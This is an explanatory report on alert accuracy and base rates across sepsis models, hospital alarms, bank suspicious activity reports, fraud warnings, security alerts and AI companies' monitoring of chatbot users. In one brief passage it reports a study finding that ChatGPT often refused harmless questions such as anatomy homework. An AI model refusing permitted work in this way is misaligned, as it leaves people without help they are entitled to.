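Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save lives. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis every few minutes. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model covering 38,455 hospital stays, of which 7% involved sepsis.

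The sepsis model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the threshold the hospital used, the model would have triggered alerts for 18% of all patients, with a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. Only 183 of the patients with an alert, or about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received prompt antibiotics. The PPV is higher than that of most suicide alerts, and it might be acceptable if the alerts more often revealed patients whom doctors had missed.

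A later study from the same university showed that the model's scores partly reflected what doctors already suspected. When Kamran and colleagues (2024) used scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87% of the time. That fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, little better than chance, when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. A doctor who orders the test already suspects infection, so an alert after that point adds little.

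These 2021 figures describe the original model and don't apply to the revised version Epic released in 2022. STAT reported that the revision used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, relied less on doctors' antibiotic orders and came with advice that hospitals train it on their own patients. Local training can make its accuracy differ between hospitals, so a good result at one is weak evidence of how well it works at another.

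Even the original may have helped in some settings. In a randomised trial in an Ohio emergency department, where staff have not yet examined arriving patients, doctors and pharmacists who saw its alerts gave antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner.

### Reducing the number of alarms

Hospitals can remove some alarms without any loss. UCSF silenced its alarms for a heart rhythm that needs no treatment according to guidelines, which removed more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, though this was only about 1% of the total. Drew and colleagues also calculated that delaying the ventricular tachycardia alarm by ten seconds would have eliminated 85% of the true but mostly harmless alarms, while keeping all 12 that signalled a life-threatening episode.

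Larger reductions usually involve a trade-off. Paine and colleagues found eight studies of practical ways to reduce alarms, including these four:

| Setting | Change | Alarms | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery room (randomised trial) | Lowered the oxygen limit from 90% to 85% | 61% fewer | 6% had low oxygen for over a minute, against 2% |
| Heart unit | Wider limits and regraded alarms | 89% fewer audible alarms | No increase in adverse events |
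| Children's ward | Wider limits, delays, new electrodes daily, earlier end to monitoring | From 180 to 40 per patient per day | No missed deterioration |
| Adult ward | Monitored every patient's oxygen, with wide limits and delays | 4 per patient per day; earlier rate unknown | Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges |

The adult ward had the best result for patients, but it introduced monitoring for everyone at the same time. Rescues may have fallen because having monitors helped nurses notice problems earlier, rather than because the alarms were rare. The randomised trial is the clearest evidence that reducing alarms can put patients at risk. Lowering the oxygen level that triggered an alarm cut alarms sharply, but more patients spent over a minute short of oxygen, presumably because the alarm that would have prompted help came later or not at all.

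Simple before-and-after comparisons can also mislead. In one of the eight studies, nurses changed patients' electrodes every day and alarms fell by 46%. *Effect of Nursing Interventions on Physiologic Monitor Alarm Rates* (Mammone, 2014) tested daily skin preparation and high-quality electrodes in one neuroscience intensive care unit, with a second unit as a control. The new routine did not significantly reduce technical alarms, heart rhythm alarms or the share of rhythm alarms that were false. Combining a lower oxygen limit with a longer delay did reduce oxygen alarms, while oxygen alarms in the control unit increased.

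Paine and colleagues' review gives no response times for any of the eight programmes, only five of which measured safety. The main expected benefit of these programmes, that nurses will come faster when fewer alarms sound, is therefore largely untested.

The closest evidence comes from nurses' reports. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, studied a 56-bed intensive care unit after installing software that suggested new limits when a nurse kept silencing the same alarm. The alarms it covered fell by only 4.7%, from 3.82 to 3.64 an hour for each bed. Afterwards, fewer nurses said they had seen someone ignore an important alarm, and nurses reported spending less time on alarms that needed no action. But such a small reduction seems unlikely to have changed their attention much, and knowing that the hospital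 had just introduced software to help them may have affected their answers. The study found no alarm-related adverse events before or after the change, so it could not show whether patients became safer.

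## What investigators, analysts and bank customers do with alerts

A bank investigator who reports a customer to the authorities may never find out whether the suspicion was right, whereas a nurse who answers a monitor alarm can look at the patient and often learns within a minute whether the alarm mattered. Security analysts can usually check an alert, but so few involve a real attack that they may go months without seeing one. Banks also send some alerts to customers, who may be on the phone to a fraudster when the warning appears.

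### From a flagged payment to a police inquiry

US banks use software to monitor transactions for signs of money laundering. For example, it may send an alert when a customer makes several cash deposits just below $10,000. Banks must report cash transactions above that amount, and splitting a larger sum to avoid the report is a crime called structuring. An investigator checks the account's history, may ask the customer about the money, and then closes the alert or passes it on. If the bank suspects a crime involving at least $5,000, it must file a suspicious activity report (SAR), normally within 30 days. The report goes into a database that police and other agencies can search, kept by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

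The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, surveyed 19 of its members. Its report, *Getting to Effectiveness*, gives their 2017 figures for each step in handling alerts.

| Step | Number | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | About 16 million | |
| SARs filed | Over 640,000 | 4% |
| SARs that led to a follow-up inquiry by law enforcement | About 26,000 (estimate) | 4% |

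The last row applies the median follow-up rate to all 19 banks, although that rate comes only from banks that kept records of inquiries. If that rate holds for all of them, about one alert in 600 led law enforcement to contact the bank. The banks employed more than 14,000 people on this work and related compliance, or about one for every 1,100 alerts a year.

The number of follow-up inquiries understates how useful the reports are, because an agent can read a report in the database without contacting the bank. The survey also comes from an organisation that wants lighter rules for its members, but it is one of the few sources with counts of alerts as well as reports.

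### Where "90 to 95% false" comes from

People who sell or write about monitoring software often say that 90% to 95% of its alerts are false. *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems* (Furst, 2017), a guest post on a software vendor's website, attributes this figure to a report by the accounting firm PwC. A Microsoft Azure blog post puts it at 95% to 99%, counting an alert as false if it doesn't result in a SAR. By that definition, 96% of the alerts at the 19 banks were false.

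This is the share of alerts that the bank did not report, not the share that were false. An investigator may close an alert about a real money launderer, and a bank may report an innocent customer, since the law requires only suspicion. One report can also cover several alerts. The positive predictive value (PPV) for actual money laundering is therefore unknown, and it could be well below 4% if most reports concern lawful activity.

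Software that learns from these decisions has the same problem. If a bank trains a model to predict which alerts end in a SAR, the model learns what investigators tend to report. It could become very good at predicting SARs without catching more criminals.

### What happens to the reports

Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Officials searched the database, which also holds reports of large cash transactions, more than 63.9 million times.

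The most impressive figures in the review are weaker evidence than they appear. The database contained at least one report linked to the main subject in 88.6% of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal division opened. But 66.8% of the main subjects had a cash report, which a bank must file whether or not it suspects anything, so many of them would have been in the database even if no bank had thought them suspicious.

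A better measure is the share of investigations that began with a report, which was 11.7%. Of those investigations, 89.3% began with a SAR, so SARs started about one in ten of the division's investigations. That is a real contribution, but the review doesn't give the number of SARs it took to produce it.

According to FBI figures, about 20,000 suspicious activity reports named people the agency was investigating across five programmes, including financial crime and terrorism. That is 0.4% of the year's total. The share of reports that eventually help someone must be higher, because this figure leaves out every other agency and a report may become useful years after a bank files it.

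FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 users of the database. About 91% found the information valuable, and 86% said it had helped them open a new investigation or examination. FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that objects to the searches on privacy grounds, notes that the survey measures whether officials value the data, not how effective the reports are. Every official could find the database useful even if most reports in it were useless.

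A low PPV matters less when agents search a database for reports about a known suspect than when they read new reports to find suspects they don't yet know about. A search by name returns only the reports about that suspect, so the agent doesn't have to read the millions of others. But false reports still take up banks' time and expose innocent customers to official scrutiny, even if nobody in law enforcement reads them.

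### Why banks report too much

A bank decides whether to file a report by weighing the consequences for itself, which differ from those for society. Thomson Reuters' *Suspicious Activity Reports 2023* (2023) explains that a thinly supported report carries no regulatory risk for the bank, while a missed report can lead to heavy penalties. Banks therefore use overly broad criteria, a practice known as defensive filing. The same incentive drives over-reporting in Takáts's model.

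However, a Bank Policy Institute survey found that a SAR took an average of 21.41 hours to complete, ten times FinCEN's estimate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. This is plausible for large banks, since at that rate the 640,000 reports in 2017 would have taken about half the working hours of the 14,000 employees. But FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, and avoiding even a tiny chance of a fine that large is worth 21 hours of an investigator's time.

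Inspections can strengthen this incentive. In *Testimony of Greg Baer* (2018), Baer complained to the US Senate on behalf of large banks that examiners graded the banks on things that could be counted, such as alerts generated and SARs filed, without considering whether the reports helped to catch anyone. A bank that expects an examiner to ask why its alerts have fallen has a reason not to raise its threshold.

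Regulators have begun to address this. In October, FinCEN (2025) and four other regulators published answers to banks' questions about SARs, which made three main points:

- Transactions close to $10,000 are not enough by themselves to require a report. The bank must have some reason to suspect that the customer is evading the rules.
- A bank doesn't have to carry out a separate review after each report to see whether the activity has continued. FinCEN had suggested in 2000 that banks report continuing activity at least every 90 days, and this had come to be treated as a requirement for such reviews.
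- A bank doesn't have to document a decision not to file. If it chooses to, a short statement is usually enough.

The first point could affect many alerts, because structuring accounted for 18% of alerts at the banks that recorded alert types in 2017. The third point corrects an incentive to report cases. If an investigator had to justify closing a case but faced no criticism for reporting it, reporting was safer. FinCEN's press release quotes a Treasury official as wanting to "de-prioritize low-value activity".

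None of these answers changed the law, so banks will file less only if they trust examiners to follow the answers. The 4.8 million figure can't show whether banks have started filing less, because the fiscal year ended nine days before the answers came out.

Under FinCEN's *Proposed Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution AML/CFT Programs* (2026), if a bank has set up a proper programme, FinCEN would generally take enforcement action only over a significant or systemic failure to carry it out. In deciding whether to act, FinCEN's director would also consider whether the bank gives law enforcement highly useful information and uses effective new tools such as AI. In Takáts's terms, the rule would lower the expected fine for an isolated miss and give banks some credit for informative reports.

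The rule was still a proposal in late October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). In August, FinCEN had fined UBS Financial Services a record $125 million for wilful violations. Banks may find it hard to predict which failures regulators will consider isolated. If so, they will probably keep filing defensively.

Raising the $5,000 minimum for a SAR would reduce the number of reports without necessarily making them more accurate, because it would exclude small cases whether the evidence was strong or weak. FinCEN calculated that doubling the minimum would have cut reports by 21% in 2018, according to GAO, but law enforcement agencies feared losing information they needed.

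AI could increase defensive filing by making reports quicker to write. A specialist quoted by Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to guarantee more SARs, and "not necessarily better and fewer" ones. The decision rule for thresholds also implies that a bank afraid of a fine will file at a much lower level of suspicion if a report takes ten minutes instead of 21 hours.

### Warning a customer who wants to pay

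A warning before a payment could prevent a loss, but a report afterwards can only help to recover the money or catch the criminal. Recovery is often incomplete. Victims and banks reported $362.6 million in stolen funds through FinCEN's rapid response programme in the 2025 fiscal year. Partner agencies froze half of it, and victims got back $95.5 million, or 26% of the amount reported.

US banks have sometimes been wary of talking to customers about suspicious payments, because it is illegal to reveal that a suspicious activity report (SAR) exists. In September 2026, five regulators said in a joint statement that the law doesn't forbid discussing the underlying facts. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may tell a customer that it has delayed a payment because of suspected fraud, and may ask what the payment is for, neither of which requires mentioning a SAR.

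Whether a warning works depends largely on who is making the payment. In an account takeover, a criminal has got into the account, and the real customer can recognise at once that the payment is not theirs. But only $21 million of the $182 million that FinCEN's partners froze involved account takeovers. Business email compromise, in which the fraudster typically poses as a supplier or senior colleague, accounted for $91 million, investment fraud for $40 million and phone scams for $19 million. In most of these cases, the person who receives the warning has already decided to pay.

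Fraudsters can also prepare their victims for the warning. A caller claiming to be from the bank's security team might say, "Staff may try to stop this transfer because one of them is involved in the theft." The warning then seems to confirm the caller's story. A warning should make the customer more suspicious because it is more likely to appear if the payment is a scam. But a coached customer expects it whether or not the payment is a scam, so in their mind its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it does little to raise their suspicion.

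Coaching can also defeat a phone call from the bank. If the victim has been coached to say that the money is for building work, the investigator hears a plausible answer and may release the payment. The call isn't an independent check because the fraudster has influenced the answers. Asking an employee to call the supplier on a number from an old invoice is a better check because the fraudster doesn't control that number.

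A generic warning on every transfer gives customers no information about the particular payment, even if they haven't been coached. Customers who see it every time they pay the rent are also likely to stop noticing it, as phone users did with repeated permission warnings. If a tailored warning appears only on risky payments, its appearance is evidence that the payment may be a scam. It also describes the likely scam, so the customer can compare the description with what has happened. "Has someone told you to move your money to keep it safe?" is easier to check than "Beware of fraud". This reasoning is based on how people respond to other warnings, and doesn't show how many scam payments a tailored warning would stop.

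Delaying a payment gives the customer time to end the call, talk to a relative or check a company's details. This may help when a warning doesn't, particularly if the scam depends on urgency. But a fraudster who has spent months gaining someone's trust through a fake investment can wait out the delay.

Warnings, delays and refusals also affect genuine payments. Suppose that 100 of every million payments are scams, and that the bank's system catches 80 of them but also flags 0.5% of genuine payments. It then flags about 5,000 genuine payments, so the PPV is 1.6%. Suppose also that a warning stops 30% of scam victims and 5% of customers making genuine payments.

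| Response to a flagged payment | Scams stopped | Scam victims who pay anyway | Genuine payments lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 24 | 56 | 250 |
| Refusal | 80 | 0 | 5,000 |

The warning stops about 10 genuine payments for each scam it prevents, while refusal stops about 63. A customer whose genuine payment is refused might only have to try again the next day, or might miss a house purchase. Refusing every flagged payment is therefore hard to justify at this PPV unless the sums at risk are large, but a bank could refuse the few payments with the highest scores and warn customers about the rest.

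The example also shows why a count of abandoned payments is misleading. The bank would see 274 customers abandon a payment after a warning, but only 24 of them, or 9%, would have been paying a fraudster.

### Why intrusion alerts are nearly always false

Companies protect their networks with software that records events such as logins, file changes and connections, and sends an alert when an event matches a rule. Analysts in a security operations centre decide which alerts to investigate. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that the false positive rate, rather than the ability to recognise attacks, limits how useful this software can be.

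The argument applies Bayes' rule to a very large number of events. Suppose a network records a million events a day, 20 of which belong to an attack, and the software detects all 20. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 harmless events, so the PPV is 2%. For two-thirds of the alerts to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.001%, or one harmless event in 100,000. Attackers can make such a low rate even harder to reach by changing their methods to resemble normal activity.

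Ndichu and colleagues cite a recent study of one large security centre in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At that rate, an analyst who reviewed 100 alerts a day would see a real one about once every 100 working days. The figure comes from a single organisation and could be too low if some attacks went undetected. Even if the true share were ten times higher, only 1 in 1,000 alerts would be linked to a real attack.

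Many of these alerts are accurate. In interviews that Alahmadi and colleagues published in 2022, security analysts distinguished false alarms from benign triggers, where the software correctly detects activity that turns out to be harmless. For example, if an administrator scans the company's network for weaknesses, an alert about the scan is accurate even though there is no attacker.

As with hospital monitors, the two kinds of alert need different solutions. A better rule can prevent an alert about a scan that never took place. To dismiss an alert about a real scan, the analyst or the software has to know that the administrator planned it. A vendor that sells the same rules to thousands of companies can't know this, so each company has to do some of the work itself.

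Analysts cope with the volume of alerts in ways that can let attackers through. According to Ndichu and colleagues, they suppress whole categories of alert, skim for those marked severe, and rely too much on the software's severity ratings. These habits save time on most days, but an attacker who knows that a company ignores low-severity alerts can try to trigger only those.

### Adding up weak signals

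Risk-based alerting is meant to keep weak signals without sending each one to an analyst. The software gives every alert a risk score and adds up the scores for each computer or user over a period such as a day. It notifies an analyst only when the total passes a threshold. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic may each be harmless, but all three on one computer on the same day could mean that malicious software is stealing data.

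Security teams have reported impressive results since the method appeared in 2018. One said that its true positive rate, which in this context probably means the share of alerts that were true, rose from 7% to 33%, and another cut its alerts by 80%. Teams that gained nothing had less reason to publicise it. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, carried out the first systematic test. They identified five signals that might separate attacks from harmless activity:

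| Signal | Why it might indicate an attack |
|---|---|
| Severity | The author of the rule considered the activity dangerous |
| Accumulation | Attacks can cause many alerts on one computer in a short time |
| Variety | An attack in several steps tends to trigger several different rules |
| Rarity | Attacks differ from a network's usual activity |
| Irregular timing | Routine automated tasks tend to trigger alerts at regular intervals |

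The researchers turned the signals into scores for ranking the alerts. They tested the ranking on eight sets of alerts from one company network and four test networks. On the company network, just six rules produced 15,060 alerts in a week.

Combining all five signals gave an average area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for the best single signal and 0.72 for severity alone. The combination also performed more consistently across datasets than severity alone. It needs no training data and very little computing power, so a more complex system would have to perform clearly better to be worth using.

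An AUC of 0.92 still leaves many false alerts when attacks are as rare as in the security centre above. Suppose that 100 of a million alerts are true, meaning linked to attacks, and that the scores of true and false alerts follow two bell curves of equal width. Analysts would have to review about 205,000 alerts to find half of the true ones if they ranked alerts by severity, or about 23,500 if they ranked them by the combined score. The combined score cuts the number of alerts to review by nearly nine-tenths, but analysts would still review about 470 for each true one they found. The actual figures would depend on how the highest scores are distributed.

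The test measured only how well alerts were ranked, so it can't show whether analysts with a better list would respond faster or catch more attacks. It also assumed that every alert takes the same time to review. Ndichu and colleagues found the same gap across the field, with only a small number of the 87 main studies in their review testing a system in a working security centre. Combining signals may also miss a patient attacker who triggers one common alert a week, because that attacker would score low on accumulation, variety and rarity.

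### Who finds out whether an alert was right

People can learn how much to trust an alert system only if they find out which alerts were right. Investigators, analysts and bank customers differ greatly in how often they find this out.

| Recipient and alert | How the recipient could find out | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud team, account takeover | The customer denies making the payment | Often on first contact |
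| Fraud team, scam payment | The victim realises and complains | Later, if at all |
| Money-laundering investigator | Law enforcement tells the bank | Seldom |
| Security analyst | An investigation shows what caused the alert | Soon, if someone investigates |

A fraud team can measure the PPV of its account-takeover alerts from customers' answers and adjust the threshold within days. It learns less about scams, because a coached victim may insist the payment is genuine. If the bank refuses the payment, it may never learn whether the payee was a fraudster.

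Money-laundering investigators at banks get the least feedback. When a bank files a SAR, it typically "hears nothing more", according to the American Bankers Association. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) gives a reason: law enforcement agencies usually don't track whether reports were useful, so FinCEN can't tell the banks. Congress has required the Department of Justice to publish statistics on the use of reports, and the tax authority's criminal division has been running a pilot project to give banks more feedback. Banks also get an occasional hint when an agency asks them, through FinCEN, to search for a suspect's accounts. FinCEN sent 1,065 such requests in the 2025 fiscal year, covering 6,883 people and organisations, which is very few compared with 4.8 million SARs.

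Without knowing the outcomes of reports, banks and examiners judge them by how they are written. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* describes the usual tests of quality as clear writing, correctly ticked boxes and an account of who did what, where and why. An investigator can meet these standards for years while reporting mostly innocent people, and so learn to satisfy reviewers without learning to recognise money launderers.

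Even quick feedback helps little if nobody uses it to change the alerts. In *AlertGuardian*, Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026) studied engineers who keep a large internet company's services running. They deal with faults rather than attacks, and normally find out whether something has broken. Yet more than 70% of the company's systems produced at least 200 alerts a minute, and some produced tens of thousands a day without any failure. In one system, planned restarts set off a burst of alerts every night.

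The engineers were too busy with current problems to revise the rules behind these alerts, and the company generally treated a rule as valid indefinitely once it was written. When the researchers used language models to propose improvements to 1,174 rules, the engineers accepted the changes to 375 of them (32%).

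## What AI companies' monitoring alerts have done so far

AI companies now monitor chatbot conversations for signs of suicide, self-harm and violence, and alert parents, friends and sometimes police. The companies have published little about how often these alerts are right or how many dangerous conversations their monitoring misses. When outside testers posed as teenagers in crisis on ChatGPT, their conversations triggered few alerts to parents.

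### From a conversation to an alert

When OpenAI first monitored ChatGPT, its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. They did not yet look for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The company began notifying parents in September 2025.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what happens to a conversation that may involve violence. Alerts about self-harm follow a similar route:

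1. Software scans users' messages and behaviour for warning signs.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation in context, including the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time.
3. The reviewer dismisses the case, passes it on for closer investigation or decides that the user has broken the rules, which can lead to a ban.
4. In the most serious cases, the company contacts someone else, such as a parent or the police.

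OpenAI and Meta both have a person check each case before they contact a parent or friend. The table compares their alerts.

| Alert | Recipient | When the company sends it | What the recipient learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI parental notification (September 2025) | A parent who has linked their account to their teenager's | Signs of acute distress; since July 2026, also a ban for violent activity | The general subject |
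| OpenAI Trusted Contact (May 2026) | One adult chosen by an adult user | A serious concern about self-harm | The general reason, with advice on how to talk about it |
| Meta parent alert (July 2026) | A parent who uses Instagram's supervision tools | A clear reference to self-harm, or an unclear one | That there is a concern, with advice on how to raise it |

Meta sets a low threshold for alerting parents. If a teenager's intent is unclear, it will "err on the side of caution" and tell the parent, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). OpenAI takes a similar approach. In *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua* (2025), the Indonesian edition of its parental controls announcement, it accepts that it will sometimes raise an alarm when there is no real danger, and argues that this is better than staying silent.

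Both companies assume that a needless alert does little harm compared with the good a correct one can do. That is probably true for most families, but an alert to an abusive parent could put a teenager in danger, and the company usually can't tell which parents are abusive. Trusted Contact reduces this risk because users choose who gets the alert, but it covers only adults who have set it up.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify their trusted contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Some users may then ask for help before any alert goes out, a benefit that a count of alerts would miss. If reviewers decide the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour.

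None of these alerts includes a transcript. *Meta will alert parents to teens' self-harm chats with AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta also withholds the exact message that caused the alert. This protects users' privacy, but recipients can't judge the evidence themselves. In laboratory experiments, the cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared when people could check an alarm. Parents can at least ask their child, and they are unlikely to develop alert fatigue from alerts about one child unless the system is very inaccurate. The reviewers, who read flagged conversations all day, are at much greater risk.

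### How many conversations reviewers would have to read

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The table shows how much work it would take to review everyone that a fairly accurate system flagged. The accuracy and review time are assumptions, not OpenAI's figures.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
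|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 800 million | OpenAI |
| Users with explicit signs of suicidal planning | 1.2 million | OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | Assumed |
| False positive rate, per user per week | 1% | Assumed |
| Users flagged correctly | 1.08 million | Calculated |
| Users flagged wrongly | 7.99 million | Calculated |
| PPV | 12% | Calculated |
| Review time per flagged user | 5 minutes | Assumed |
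| Reviewers needed, at 40 hours a week | About 19,000 | Calculated |

To wrongly flag only 1% of harmless users a week, as assumed, the software must have a much lower error rate per message. If each user sends 50 messages a week and the errors are independent, it can wrongly flag only about 1 in 5,000 of their messages.

Cutting the false positive rate tenfold would raise the PPV to 57% and reduce the number of reviewers needed to about 3,900. Even with no false alarms, the company would need 2,250 people to read the true cases, because explicit talk of suicide is much more common than most of the events in earlier examples. Better software therefore can't solve the staffing problem by itself.

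The workload also grows with the number of users. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and has since passed a billion. Under the same assumptions, a billion users would require nearly 24,000 reviewers, and the PPV would not change.

OpenAI would need far fewer reviewers if it reviewed conversations only when it had someone to notify. If 1% of users had a linked parent or a trusted contact, and those users were otherwise typical, about 190 reviewers would be enough. The true share is unknown. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, say OpenAI should disclose the number of linked accounts, how long notifications take to arrive and how often the system fails to send one.

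OpenAI's reviewers appear to be overstretched. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of messages and can't keep up. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, has asked how many chats the company flags each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. Outsiders could use those figures to check whether thorough review is possible. Reviewers who hurry, and who find that most flagged conversations are harmless, are likely to miss some real cases.

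The 12% is the chance that a flagged user has talked explicitly about planning suicide, not that they will attempt it. Suppose 2% of the correctly flagged users would attempt suicide within a month, and almost none of the wrongly flagged users would. The PPV for an attempt would then be about 0.24%. That is just above the 0.2% needed to justify a phone call in the earlier illustration, and far below the 9% needed for a police visit. The threshold for messaging a parent or friend is probably between the two, because the message reveals something private.

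### Testing the alerts to parents

The most detailed outside test is *ChatGPT for Teens* by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for children. It is named after a set of features and protections that OpenAI launched on August 18, 2026. Testers posing as teenagers talked to ChatGPT before and after the launch, using accounts linked to a parent. Psychiatrists had decided in advance which mental health prompts were serious enough to need a crisis resource, such as a helpline number.

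| Test | Conversations | Alerts to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| One account, before the launch | 990 prompts, of which 541 needed a crisis resource | 2, arriving three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message |
| One account, after the launch | 450 prompts, of which 251 needed a crisis resource | 2, both within an hour |
| More than a dozen new accounts | Explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, for up to an hour each | None |

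The figure that news reports focused on, two alerts in 450 prompts, isn't a measure of sensitivity, because all the prompts came from one account and nearly half didn't need a crisis resource. A parent who received an alert for each of the 251 prompts that did need a crisis resource, all about one child and within a few weeks, would probably stop reading them. One alert about suicide and another about disordered eating might be close to what a well-designed system should send at first.

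More worryingly, no further alerts came, although the testers kept raising the same subjects. Neither alert gave the time of the conversation that had triggered it, so a parent couldn't tell whether the danger had passed or was continuing that evening.

The tests on new accounts are the strongest evidence that the system misses real cases. Testers played four fictional teenagers who were in explicit danger from the first few messages. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who had used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a crisis without their parents being alerted.

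Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes these findings, arguing that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched. That can't explain the results from the 450 prompts, which came after the launch. It is also a weak defence of the earlier results, since OpenAI had promised parents alerts about self-harm almost a year before.

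The company's other objection is stronger. It told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts, because it has to check that it isn't connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. Some of the new accounts had been linked for less time than that. Common Sense Media stood by its conclusion because others had been linked for longer, but it did not say how many. If the system normally catches half of such conversations, the chance of no alerts would be about 1 in 1,000 if ten accounts had been linked for long enough, but 1 in 4 if only two had.

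The explanation based on account history is also uncertain, because the accounts that produced alerts differed from the new ones in more than how long they had been in use. They had been linked for longer and had sent many more alarming messages, and at least one was a paid account, while all the new ones were free. The test also couldn't show whether the software failed to flag the conversations or a reviewer read them and decided not to send an alert.

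Common Sense Media compares ChatGPT unfavourably with mental health apps for teenagers, where the same kind of disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Those apps have an easier task because their users are more likely to be in danger and there are far fewer conversations to review. But the test conversations were so explicit that a low base rate is a poor excuse for missing them.

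Alerts may have become faster. When Common Sense Media tested them in November 2025, they took at least 24 hours to arrive, according to Engadget. The two most recent arrived within an hour, as OpenAI has promised, but two alerts are too few to show how long parents usually wait.

An earlier study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026), tested a wider range of subjects. The researchers used an AI model to write prompts in the style of children and had people enter them from a child's account. Conversations about physical harm, pornography and health sometimes triggered an alert to the parent, but those about fraud, hate speech, malware and invasions of privacy never did. The researchers recommend extending alerts to these subjects, or at least letting parents choose which ones trigger alerts.

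OpenAI designed the system to warn parents about self-harm, so most of the missing alerts are not errors. Adding four more subjects would produce many more alerts that need no action, and might make parents pay less attention to the ones about suicide. The study found that ChatGPT often refused harmless questions about sensitive subjects, including anatomy homework and how to avoid being hacked. If similar software decided when to alert parents about those subjects, many of the alerts would be about schoolwork. A weekly summary seems a better way to report the four additional subjects.

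OpenAI faces some of the pressure to over-report that Takáts described in banks, because a court in California is handling a group of lawsuits about ChatGPT and users' mental health. Yet the tests suggest OpenAI sends parents too few alerts. This may be because reviewers are expensive and families may switch the feature off after several false alerts. A bank, by contrast, can file a weak report without worrying that the customer will leave.

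### Tumbler Ridge and referrals to police

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's software had flagged the attacker's conversations about gun violence in June 2025, and that employees had debated whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not report it, because it saw no credible and imminent plan.

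The software and the first human review had therefore worked, and more sensitive detection would have made no difference. The case did not meet the final threshold, which was for contacting the police. It is hard to know whether a referral would have prevented the attack, since Canadian police had already dealt with the attacker over mental health concerns.

OpenAI set out looser criteria in April. It still refers cases only when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, but it no longer requires the user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. This should catch more real attackers, but it will also lead to more referrals of harmless people, because writing about violence without mentioning a target or date is weaker evidence of a plan.

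A rough calculation shows how difficult these decisions are. Suppose that 100 of a billion users are planning a serious attack, and that software flags 90 of them along with 0.01% of everyone else. It flags about 100,000 harmless users, so the PPV is 0.09%. To reach the 9% that justified a police visit in the earlier illustration, reviewers would have to find further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 110. If preventing an attack did ten times as much good as the illustration assumed, a ratio of 11 would be enough. The reviewers have to find this evidence in the user's account activity, because they can't interview anyone.

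After an attack, the warning signs in the attacker's account look obvious, but the public doesn't see the thousands of similar accounts whose owners never attacked anyone. OpenAI could help outsiders judge its criteria for referring cases to the police by publishing how many cases its reviewers consider, how many they refer and what the police find.

So far, OpenAI has published only the number of referrals it has made to law enforcement. The company made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 and credits them with disrupting violent plots, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). It did not give the number of cases it had reviewed, the countries involved, the number of arrests or a figure for any earlier quarter. The 200 could include 150 serious plots or five. Even if every referral was justified, the total can't show how many attackers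 the company missed.

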